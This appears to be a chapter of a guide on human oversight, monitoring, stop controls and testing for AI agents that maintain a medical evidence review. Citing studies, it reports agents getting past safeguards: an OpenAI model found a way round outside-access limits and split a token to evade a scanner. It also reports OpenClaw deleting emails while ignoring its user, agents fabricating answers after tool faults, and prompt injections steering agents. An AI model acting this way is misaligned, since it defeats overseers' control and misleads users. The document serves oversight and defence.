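The drug review could also send its calculations to a specialist agent run by a university or a company. Reid and colleagues divide such arrangements into three tiers by the rules the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on shared rules. In open environments, agents may encounter unfamiliar agents, with no common authority over them.

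Using a model from a company such as Anthropic doesn't by itself move the review out of the singular tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its AI supplier as jointly deploying one agent. The tier changes when the review's agent starts dealing with a separate agent that someone else governs. This can happen unnoticed, for example if a trial's authors let their own agent answer the review's emails.

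| Protection | All agents belong to the review | Partner under shared rules | Unknown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | The review sets them for every agent | The review can limit only its own agents; the partner limits the specialist | The review can limit only its own agents |
| Knowing who is acting | The review issues the identities | The partners need a shared identity system | The identity may be false, and one party can pose as many |
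| Tracing an error | One log can cover every step | Each side has its own log, and the two may not fit together | There may be no log on the other side |
| Testing | The review can test all agents together | Joint tests require the partner's cooperation | The review has to test against imitations |
| Undoing a mistake | The harness can restore the record | Anything already sent requires the partner's help | There may be nobody to ask |

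A contract can restore some of what the review loses, for example by requiring the partner to keep signed logs, report incidents, take part in joint tests and delete data on request. It should also define terms such as "12 months", because the two sides may count them differently and a fixed format won't reveal this.

The review agent keeps full control over what it sends and what it accepts. It can send only the published patient numbers and treat the answer as outside text, as it would a paper. Statistics are a better task to hand off than quality judgments because the agent can check the answer with much less work.

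There is little reason to use unknown agents in a medical review. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty in an open environment as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. They cite a study that recorded 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### What a communication standard guarantees

Agents from different organisations need a common way to communicate. The best-known standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. An agent using A2A publishes a description of its skills and how to connect and log in. Other agents can then send it tasks, follow their progress and receive the results in a predictable form.

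A2A relies on ordinary web security for encryption and login. If both sides set this up properly, the review team can be reasonably sure which system the review is connected to and that nobody altered a message in transit. A2A doesn't check whether the partner's agent is competent or its answer correct. It also leaves each organisation to decide what a logged-in agent may do, and it can't guarantee that a person authorised the task or that a correctly formatted message is free of hidden instructions.

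There is little direct evidence on how well agents linked by A2A resist attacks. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a very small test in which agents linked this way revealed protected information in three of five runs of one trial and in none of the runs of two others. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that agents can leak protected information even when they follow the standard.

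If a partner ran the drug review's statistics agent, the agent might reply over A2A that condition 14 no longer applied. The harness should ignore that message, even if it is authentic and correctly formatted, because the editor hasn't recorded a decision.

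## What people must approve, check and be able to stop

Most of the drug review's safeguards ultimately rely on the editor, who has two hours a week and should spend them on the decisions where a person makes the most difference.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, review a finished version before it goes public, check a sample of the agent's work afterwards, or interrupt the agent during a run. The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how far its effects reach.

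Approval makes the agent wait, so it suits actions that are irreversible or that affect people outside the project. Such actions seem rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different in medicine.

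For the drug review, the division could look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who or what it affects | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, screening and taking notes | Yes, if the log is complete | Later runs | Sampling afterwards |
| Adding a warning to a claim | Yes, in a moment | Readers of that claim | The agent acts and the editor hears about it |
| Changing a claim or a rating | Yes, but later runs may already rely on it | Every later run | Approval |
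| Asking a trial's authors for data | No | People outside the review | Approval; the editor sends the message |
| Publishing a new version | Only partly | Patients and their doctors | Review of the whole version |
| Continuing a run that is going wrong | Not the money it has spent | The budget and the record | Interruption by the harness |

The editor needs to review the whole version because changes that are fine separately can together produce a result nobody intended. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

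In the drug review, the editor might approve one change that adds a trial in patients under 75 and another that moves the age limits into a table at the end. Each change is reasonable, but a doctor who reads only the main text would think the result applies to all adults.

### The case for approving each step

A person may not be able to stop an agent before it does damage. OpenClaw was deleting emails from Summer Yue's inbox while she was still running to her computer to stop it. If the software had required her approval for each deletion, she could have refused before losing any emails.

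Early checks also save work, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time when the agents asked for confirmation at calculated points along the way than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. This doesn't support approving every step. The calculation weighs time spent checking against time spent redoing work, and one participant in an earlier part of the study would rather have done the task by hand than check each step.

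The most direct comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. When an automated reviewer let some actions through and asked about the rest, people blocked 53.9%. People who had set rules in advance blocked about 40%.

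The rules did badly mostly because few of them settled a decision in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes and the participants had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real bank account. The editor of the drug review would still do better with a rule such as "never change a rating without a new study", which saves time every week, than with "ask me about ratings", which only postpones the decision.

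### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approving every step works only if the person keeps paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many actions stop looking closely at them. Hospitals have long had a similar problem, alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear many false alarms react more slowly to real ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is little evidence of how carefully users check them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about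 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Adding human review would have raised that to only 89.6%, because people stopped just 6 commands that the check let through. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may well have cared less about a deleted file than its owner would.

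The results still matter for the drug review because attention was poor even at the start. The editor gets 12 proposals a week instead of hundreds a day, which should reduce fatigue but doesn't guarantee careful reading. More encouragingly, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single commands. A proposed change to a medical claim is probably closer to a plan, since the editor can disagree with its meaning.

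Uninformative approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

A long series of approvals is also weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from tiredness or deadlines instead of growing trust. The drug review's harness therefore shouldn't start approving a kind of change automatically just because the editor has accepted the last 50. If p, the chance that a change is wrong, is estimated from the editor's past rejections, it will be too low when the editor was tired and rejected too few changes, and the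 agents will look more reliable than they are.

Even a rested reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's answer without looking for evidence against it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones and still felt confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

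The most important errors in the drug review are hidden. For example, a claim that is missing its age limit still reads well and cites a real paper.

### The case for monitoring with the power to interrupt

Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but intervene more. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

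That reading is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. In a medical review, checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as producing it. Nobody is watching when the drug review runs at 6 a.m. on Monday, either, so it can't rely on a person's instinct for when to step in.

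Programs can do some of this monitoring. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which files an agent used to make other files and compares each important action with the user's original restrictions. In 120 runs containing an attack, one agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without the program and 6 with it. The number of harmless tasks completed fell only slightly, from 104 of 120 to 100. Complete records matter more to this kind of monitor than a clever model does. When parts of the log were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced completion to 76.7%.

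A less obvious problem with using a language model as the monitor is that it may reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that check other models' work. Giving the checkers a detailed account of how the work was done reduced the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of correct work they rejected from 39% to 60%. At those rates, the drug review would get about two more false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, the extra alarms would take a sixth of the editor's time. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it describes reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

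*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can hardly control. The drug review's editor doesn't face that choice. The agents can't publish or send email, so approving each search would add almost nothing. The editor should approve the 12 changes and the published version, leave it to the harness to interrupt a run, and check a sample of the rest.

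### What the editor should see

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the approval screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
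| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance, because the study had only 20 people per screen. The combined statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The volunteers were also partly expecting trouble, since half the requests were bad. An editor who sees one bad change in a hundred will find it harder to stay alert.

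A display designed to help people check an agent's work can also give them false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

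So the drug review's page should begin with the change and its evidence, and put the agents' account of their work behind a link. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plans and previews of the exact difference between two versions among the most informative displays. For each change, the editor needs that difference, the source passage, any unmet binding conditions, and a list of what the agents didn't check.

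The open question about trial 96 could look like this on Wednesday 14 October:

| Part of the page | What the editor sees |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Accept trial 96, exclude it, or wait for the journal |
| Difference from the current version | If accepted, claim 87 would rest on two trials with 1,621 patients instead of one with 821. Admissions would change from 10.0% and 15.4% to 9.7% and 15.2%. Confidence could rise from moderate to high |
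| Source passage | The sentences with the patient numbers from both trials, each linked to its page, and the journal's notice of 8 October |
| Unmet conditions | Condition 14: the editor must check the expression of concern before trial 96 can change claim 87 |
| Not checked | Whether the two trials can be combined, since one counts 12 months from the first dose and the other from the last. No agent has seen the list showing how patients were assigned |
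| Also affected | Claims 112 and 140, which depend on claim 87 |
| Undoing it | Easy until publication, only partly possible afterwards |

The links should open the paper at the cited passage. One of the researchers interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues valued a tool because it did this. Others reported that a model had moved citations, while revising text, to sentences they didn't support. A reader can notice this error only by comparing the claim with the passage.

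"Not checked" is the hardest part to fill in, because an agent may not know what it overlooked. The harness can fill in some of it from the log, such as papers that no agent read beyond the abstract, databases that didn't respond, and source checks that didn't finish. Hossain and colleagues treat missing evidence as a result separate from both safe and forbidden. If the page shows nothing when a check didn't run, the editor will reasonably assume that it ran and found no problem.

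### The editor's two hours

Suppose the editor spends five minutes instead of ten on each of the 12 proposed changes, and uses the hour saved to check 12 claims that haven't changed. The editor will probably catch fewer errors in the proposals than the 90% assumed for a ten-minute check, but without the checks on unchanged claims, nobody would ever look again at a mistake that got through.

The harness should choose the 12 unchanged claims at random and not repeat any until it has chosen all 200. The agents mustn't choose them, since they would tend to pick claims they understood well. At this pace, the editor gets through the whole record in about 17 weeks.

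If 5% of the 200 claims are wrong, the record contains 10 wrong claims. The chance that n random claims include none of them is

(200 − n)/200 × (199 − n)/199 × … × (191 − n)/191.

In a single week, the editor checks 12 claims and has about a 47% chance of coming across at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, the editor must check 51 claims, which takes until the fifth week. If there are fewer errors, it takes much longer.

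| Wrong claims among the 200 | Chance of meeting one in a single week | Claims needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 73% | 27 | 3 weeks |
| 10 (5%) | 47% | 51 | 5 weeks |
| 2 (1%) | 12% | 155 | 13 weeks |

These figures assume that the editor recognises every error. If a five-minute check catches only 80% of them, the editor has to check 64 claims instead of 51, and the search takes six weeks. Even then, the editor has probably found only a few of the 10 wrong claims. The sample can reveal that the record has a problem, but to find the other errors, the editor should check claims that came from the same source, agent or run as the errors already found.

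If the agents start proposing 24 changes a week, something has to give:

- Five minutes for each change takes the full two hours, and the sampling stops.
- Keeping the sample leaves two and a half minutes per change, barely enough to open the paper.
- Checking only 12 leaves another 12 waiting every week, or 120 after ten weeks.
- Keeping both at five minutes takes three hours, at an extra cost of $120 a week.

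Sampling unchanged claims is the easiest check to drop because nobody notices the difference that week, which is a good reason to protect it. A better solution is for the editor to check only some of the small corrections. If 8 of the 24 changes are small corrections, such as page numbers, the source checker can handle those and the editor can look at 2 of them. The editor then checks 18 changes in 90 minutes and has time for 6 unchanged claims. Reaching 51 claims would take nine weeks instead of five, but every important change would still get five minutes.

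The editor's work needs checking as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm. If people approve almost everything without reading it, the agent acts more independently than its official settings specify.

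The drug review would need planted errors because the editor's rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully they check. If 7% of changes are wrong and the source checker catches 80% of those, only about two wrong changes reach the editor in three months, and there is an 11% chance that none do. An editor who rejects nothing in that time could be careless or have had nothing to reject. Planting one error a month would help to tell which.

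### When nobody answers

As with the agents' unanswered questions, silence never counts as approval, so a proposed change waits until a person decides.

A named deputy also has to be able to act while the editor is away. The deputy should have a separate account, be able to read a clinical trial, know where the stop control is and have agreed to the dates. They should have opened the approval page before they need it to deal with something like a retraction. The deputy could stop the agents, reject changes and approve warnings. The editor may prefer to be the only one who can publish or lift binding conditions, as long as those decisions can wait.

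The agents should do less the longer nobody responds. In the drug review, the rules might be:

- **After one missed Wednesday:** the agents carry on, and the harness reminds both the editor and the deputy.
- **After two:** 24 proposals are waiting. The agents continue to search and screen but stop drafting changes.
- **After four:** the weekly runs pause, while an ordinary program continues to check the 300 papers for retractions. The published review shows the date when a person last checked it.

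If the agents kept drafting during an editor's four-week absence, 48 proposals would be waiting at the end of it. The editor could clear 24 a week by giving up all sampling, but 12 new ones would arrive each week, so catching up would take four weeks. Pausing only postpones the work, but it lets the agents draft one change per claim from all the new papers together, instead of four successive revisions.

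A pause must be deliberate and visible. Tarre reports that ChatGPT pauses a scheduled task if the user deletes the chat it belongs to. An editor who deleted old chats could stop the weekly search by accident.

### Stopping the agents and starting them again

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of taking an agent out of service. The agent was a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI had released it only to some of its own staff. OpenAI told the model to post the results of one public benchmark to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that blocked outside access, found one, and posted to GitHub.

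In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token. A reviewer looking at either piece alone would have had little reason to object.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited access only after this testing.

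OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks, but this is its own assessment, based on a small number of replays. Other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, so the episode is better evidence for being able to stop agents than for the safety of what came afterwards.

Stopping also didn't undo everything. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was a useful idea about training, but if the drug review published a wrong claim about a side effect, copies could spread in the same way.

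The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yue's agent ignored her messages, and a message may not reach a model during a long step. In the drug review, one button should end the current run, cancel the timers and waiting events, withdraw every agent's access, and block the publishing program. It should keep the transcript so the editor can find out what happened. The editor and the deputy should both try the button before the first unattended run.

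The harness should also be able to stop a run itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way after someone refuses permission, so repeated attempts are a useful warning sign. Anthropic's automated check goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. With no user present, the drug review's harness should instead pause the run and contact the editor. It can retry a run that crashed, but it shouldn't retry one it stopped for this reason.

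A false alarm early on Monday would do little harm, because the editor or the deputy could restart the run before Wednesday. Reid and colleagues are more worried about warnings increasing faster than people can respond to them. If every run pauses, the editor will soon restart them without checking them.

After a serious failure, the editor can follow OpenAI's sequence for restarting. Someone first finds the cause. The agents then repeat the failed run on a copy of the record, with publishing switched off. If the result is good several times in a row, the editor watches one real run from start to finish before the weekly schedule resumes.

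### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

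Most work to keep research up to date falls outside Article 14 because updating a literature review isn't one of the listed uses. That could change if someone turned the drug review into software that recommends treatment for individual patients, because such software may count as a medical device.

Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can access, requiring human approval at important points such as before irreversible actions, and checking regularly that the people giving approval are still paying attention.

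For the drug review, the rules set by publishers of evidence reviews will probably matter sooner than either of these. Cochrane and its partners already hold authors responsible for any AI they use, so the editor would have to answer for a wrong claim whether or not the law required a check.

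## Testing the system and finding failures that raise no alarm

The editor is responsible for every wrong claim, so it makes sense to find out how the agents fail before anyone relies on their work. A crash is fairly easy to handle because it leaves an error message. Silent failures, which give no one a warning they can act on, are a bigger risk. For example, if a database returns only half of the week's papers without an error, the drug review's agents will still produce a report that looks normal.

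### Replaying past weeks

The editor can first test the agents on past weeks. The harness loads the record from a given Monday, gives the agents only the papers available by then, saves their results and moves on to the next week. Running several months this way might take a day or two, and the editor can compare the results with what researchers have since learned about those papers.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for such a test. Like ReLiveGym, it shows agents only what was public on the simulated date. It replays the news from January to March 2026 while agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. The agents search an archive of 7.36 million articles and have no internet access. The researchers ran each model three times. GPT 5.5 did best, with 25% of its answers correct.

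Goel and colleagues built the archive because date filters on ordinary search engines let through information from after the cutoff date. In one test, an agent searched with Brave on a simulated date of 30 January. Brave returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medal winners of an Olympic race in February. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer.

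Medical databases can leak in the same way, because they often add a retraction label to the original entry. Agents searching with a date filter would then see an old paper with a warning that nobody had at the time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that filtering by date doesn't restore earlier versions of revised data. The editor therefore needs dated copies of the search results and papers, and should start saving them now if there are none.

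*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that the model can also leak later information into a test, because it may have learned in training how past events turned out. The replayed weeks should therefore come from after the model's training data ends, which may leave only a few months. Older weeks still work for testing whether the harness saves its files or removes duplicates.

In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 got 24.8% of the answers right when it updated its forecasts day by day, but 31.2% when it researched each question afresh one day before the answer came out. Some of that gap may come from giving each question its own session in the second case. The editor could still check for a similar gap at the end of a replay by having a fresh agent write a few claims from all the papers, then comparing them with the claims that the agents had revised week by week.

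In the other test, every model started from the weakest model's forecasts. None recovered enough to do better than making no forecast, even models that did much better from their own starting point. For the drug review, at least one replay should start from a record that contains mistakes.

### Planting errors and retractions

A replay in which nothing goes wrong can't show how the agents handle failures, so the editor has to cause some deliberately. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. They broke a tool in each of 2,100 runs, for example by locking a database or returning only some of its rows.

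The agents found the right answer anyway in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. One agent added up half the rows in a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

Agents did worst with partial data, making up answers in 38% of those runs. When the system refused access outright, they admitted failure 78% of the time. The type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in made-up answers, and the model only about 4%. The models tested included the small Llama 3.1 8B and none of today's strongest, so the rates may be lower now. The pattern still makes sense for any model, because an agent can't respond to an error it hasn't noticed.

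Ordinary code compared each final answer with the tools' output, and a stronger model monitored the steps. Together, these checks cut the share of runs that gave a made-up answer after a fault from 17.3% to 10.8%.

Retractions need their own test because a model probably won't recognise a retracted paper by itself. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. If the drug review's agents pass a retraction test, the editor should check in the log that they looked up the paper's status.

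On a copy of the record, the editor could plant these six faults:

| Planted fault | Good response | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| A database returns 25 of the week's 50 records without an error | The run reports an incomplete search | A normal report on 25 papers |
| A database rejects the login | The run reports that the search failed | "Nothing new this week" |
| A journal retracts a trial that supports four claims | All four claims get the status "needs recheck" | The claims stay as they are |
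| A claim contains a wrong patient number | The source checker reports it when a new trial reopens the claim | The new draft repeats the number |
| A preprint returns as a journal article with a new title | The article replaces the preprint | The trial counts twice |
| The weekly timer doesn't fire | The editor gets a message by noon | Nobody notices |

### Repeating runs and working beside people

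Because results vary so much between runs, the editor should replay each week several times from the same saved state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency in results, in the steps an agent takes, and in cost. For the drug review, the editor can compare which papers each run kept, which databases it searched and how much it spent. If two runs reach the same conclusion but one skipped a database, the editor should find out why.

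After the replays, the agents can work alongside people for 12 weeks with the publishing program switched off. Each week, the editor screens the 50 abstracts before seeing the agents' choices, because seeing those first would risk automation bias. This takes 50 minutes a week at one minute per abstract. The editor can then open the papers on which they and the agents disagree.

Over 12 weeks this covers 600 papers, about 60 of them relevant. The editor and the agents can both make mistakes, and the test won't detect a relevant paper that both reject. The live weeks are still worthwhile because databases change their formats and passwords expire, which rarely happens in a frozen archive.

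### What clean weeks prove

Suppose all 12 live weeks go well. If each weekly run fails independently with probability p, the chance of 12 clean runs is (1 − p)¹², which is 5% when p is about 22%. At 95% confidence, 12 clean weeks therefore rule out only failure rates above about 22% per run, and a 22% rate would mean about 11 bad weeks a year.

With 60 clean replayed weeks, the limit falls to about 5%, or two to three bad weeks a year. The same calculation applies to planted faults. If the agents catch all 20 planted retractions, they could still miss up to 14% of future ones.

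The runs probably aren't independent. They use the same model, instructions and harness, so an unusual character that breaks one run would break any of them. If no journal issued a correction during the replayed months, all 60 runs passed without being tested on one. Each run also starts from the record the previous run saved, and Jin and colleagues found that an agent's bad habits can persist through a whole simulated month.

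A common rough correction replaces n runs with n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of only 0.1, 60 runs count as about nine, and the limit rises from 5% to 29%. Nobody knows the correlation for the drug review. Six replays of ten weeks, each starting from a different checked record, would probably be more informative than one chain of 60, but at least one long chain is still needed to see whether errors build up. The count has to start again after a change of model or a major change to the harness.

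The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If the editor saw nothing more than a report arriving every Monday, the 12 weeks show only that the agents can produce reports.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such failures happen in a working system. Wu runs a personal assistant built around OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The assistant's roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, analyse them and send digests to its one user. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

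The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. The complexity of the code had little to do with how long they lasted. The longest failures were in places no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions or mismatches between the list of jobs and the jobs that actually ran.

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice. The last column of the table shows how each could occur in the drug review.

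| Class | Incidents | Example from Wu's system | Possible case in the drug review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Quirks of the computer or software environment | 1 | A badly encoded character stopped a monitoring script for a week | A symbol in a paper's title stops the search program, but only on the live server |
| B: Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days | A database renames the field that holds publication dates |
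| C: Lost or watered-down error messages | 5 | The user saw "502: Bad Gateway" when the actual cause was a used-up quota | The editor learns that a run failed, but not which database caused it |
| D: Errors that a model turns into a false account | 4 | An error page became an industry analysis | An agent summarises an error page as if it were an abstract |
| E: Forgotten steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule | After a change of server, nobody reconnects the retraction alerts |

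The 60-day failure belongs to class E. Backups to an external drive stopped working, and Wu tried six wrong explanations before finding that macOS was blocking scheduled programs from the drive. macOS was also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

In the 13-hour case, an agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the software used it as a control file, and any text in it made the model answer with a short code. The software removed that code from outgoing messages, so every reply to the user arrived empty.

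#### The platform crisis that never happened

The most worrying incident began with one malformed character in text from the web. A nightly job was sending about 290 notes to a language model in batches to collect interesting signals. The character cut one request short, and the server returned error 400 because it couldn't read the request.

The program wrote its error messages to the same output as its results, so they ended up in the file of collected signals. A second model call, meant to find connections among those signals, turned the many error messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. There had been no crisis, and the real attack on Hugging Face came later, in July.

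Each part of the system did roughly what its designer intended. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the user receives a believable report instead of an error or nothing. The most important repair was a very small change that sent error messages to a separate channel, where the model couldn't read them as data.

In another digest, the model wrote that the user had released a new version of a program. The version existed only in an internal list of changes, and the model had inferred the release from research papers in its context. In the drug review, a model making a similar mistake could write "no serious side effects were reported" after a trial's safety table failed to download.

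#### What found the failures

A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks caught almost none of them. Wu acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

Wu audited the first 15 incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them, although in two cases they could have given a partial warning. This result has the same problem, because an incident that the checks had prevented would never have been listed. A more useful finding is that 12 of the 15 involved a type of problem that no check had ever covered. By Wu's own scoring, checks added afterwards would at least half block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87%). So automatic checks seem good at stopping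 known failures from returning but poor at anticipating new ones.

The study has serious limits. It covers one system with one operator, who may be unusually attentive, and includes only failures that somebody eventually found. Wu and Anthropic's Claude classified the incidents, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Claude also helped build the system and write the incident reports, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the counts, but the percentages can't be used to predict how often another system will fail in these ways. The descriptions of how the failures happened are more useful than the rates.

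### An automated reader

If a person reading the output finds most silent failures, a program that reads it every day might find them sooner. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt at such a program, called an observer, from the summer of 2026. The observer first applies five fixed rules to check text meant for the user for signs such as error codes. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text and must quote the words it flags. Ordinary code discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

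In a test on stored examples, the observer caught all six known failures, which isn't surprising because Wu had written the rules from past incidents. It missed all four failures of a new kind. It raised no alarm about the four harmless texts, but with so few texts, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 53%.

The observer also could not detect most failures. Of the 24 incidents Wu labelled, 16 left nothing in the user's messages for it to read. For example, a job that never runs produces no text to check.

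A preliminary run of the observer raised a false alarm about repeated star ratings, which Wu fixed. Wu then ran it for 26 days without letting it affect the system's quality scores or send alerts, and it found nothing. It again found nothing in 12 recorded days of live operation. Wu had promised beforehand not to present a quiet period as a success, and reports the observer's live accuracy as undefined. A later count added 56 live records, also without a finding. Either the system produced no failures that the observer could detect, or the observer missed them.

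The observer also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and, because that sample ended in the middle of a word, wrongly flagged the report as cut off. This mistake led to Wu's rule about exact quotations.

In another case, the observer's findings were supposed to affect the quality scores from the day it went live. But the program added them only after preparing the scoring request, so they changed nothing, even though the reports described them as included. The observer's tests had also been writing invented results into its live history for about two months.

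Wu later found the same weakness in ordinary checking programs. One reported that a log was intact after someone had deleted all of it. A scan for leaked passwords gave the same reassuring message whether it found nothing or couldn't run.

This trial shares the limits of Wu's earlier study, including Claude's role in the work and the draft, so it can't establish how well automated readers work in general. Still, a few rules of this kind would add little computation to the drug review, since the language model runs only when a rule matches. They could flag error codes in drafts, or a week in which every cited paper came from one database. People would then be free to look for problems that no rule covers yet.

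### Alarms for runs that never start

The harness can't report that it is switched off. The drug review therefore needs an alarm on a separate service, which contacts the editor and the deputy if no message arrives from the harness by noon on any Monday. The harness should send the message only after it has saved the results, and include the number of papers it found. If it sent the message at the start, a run that crashed at 6:05 wouldn't set off the alarm.

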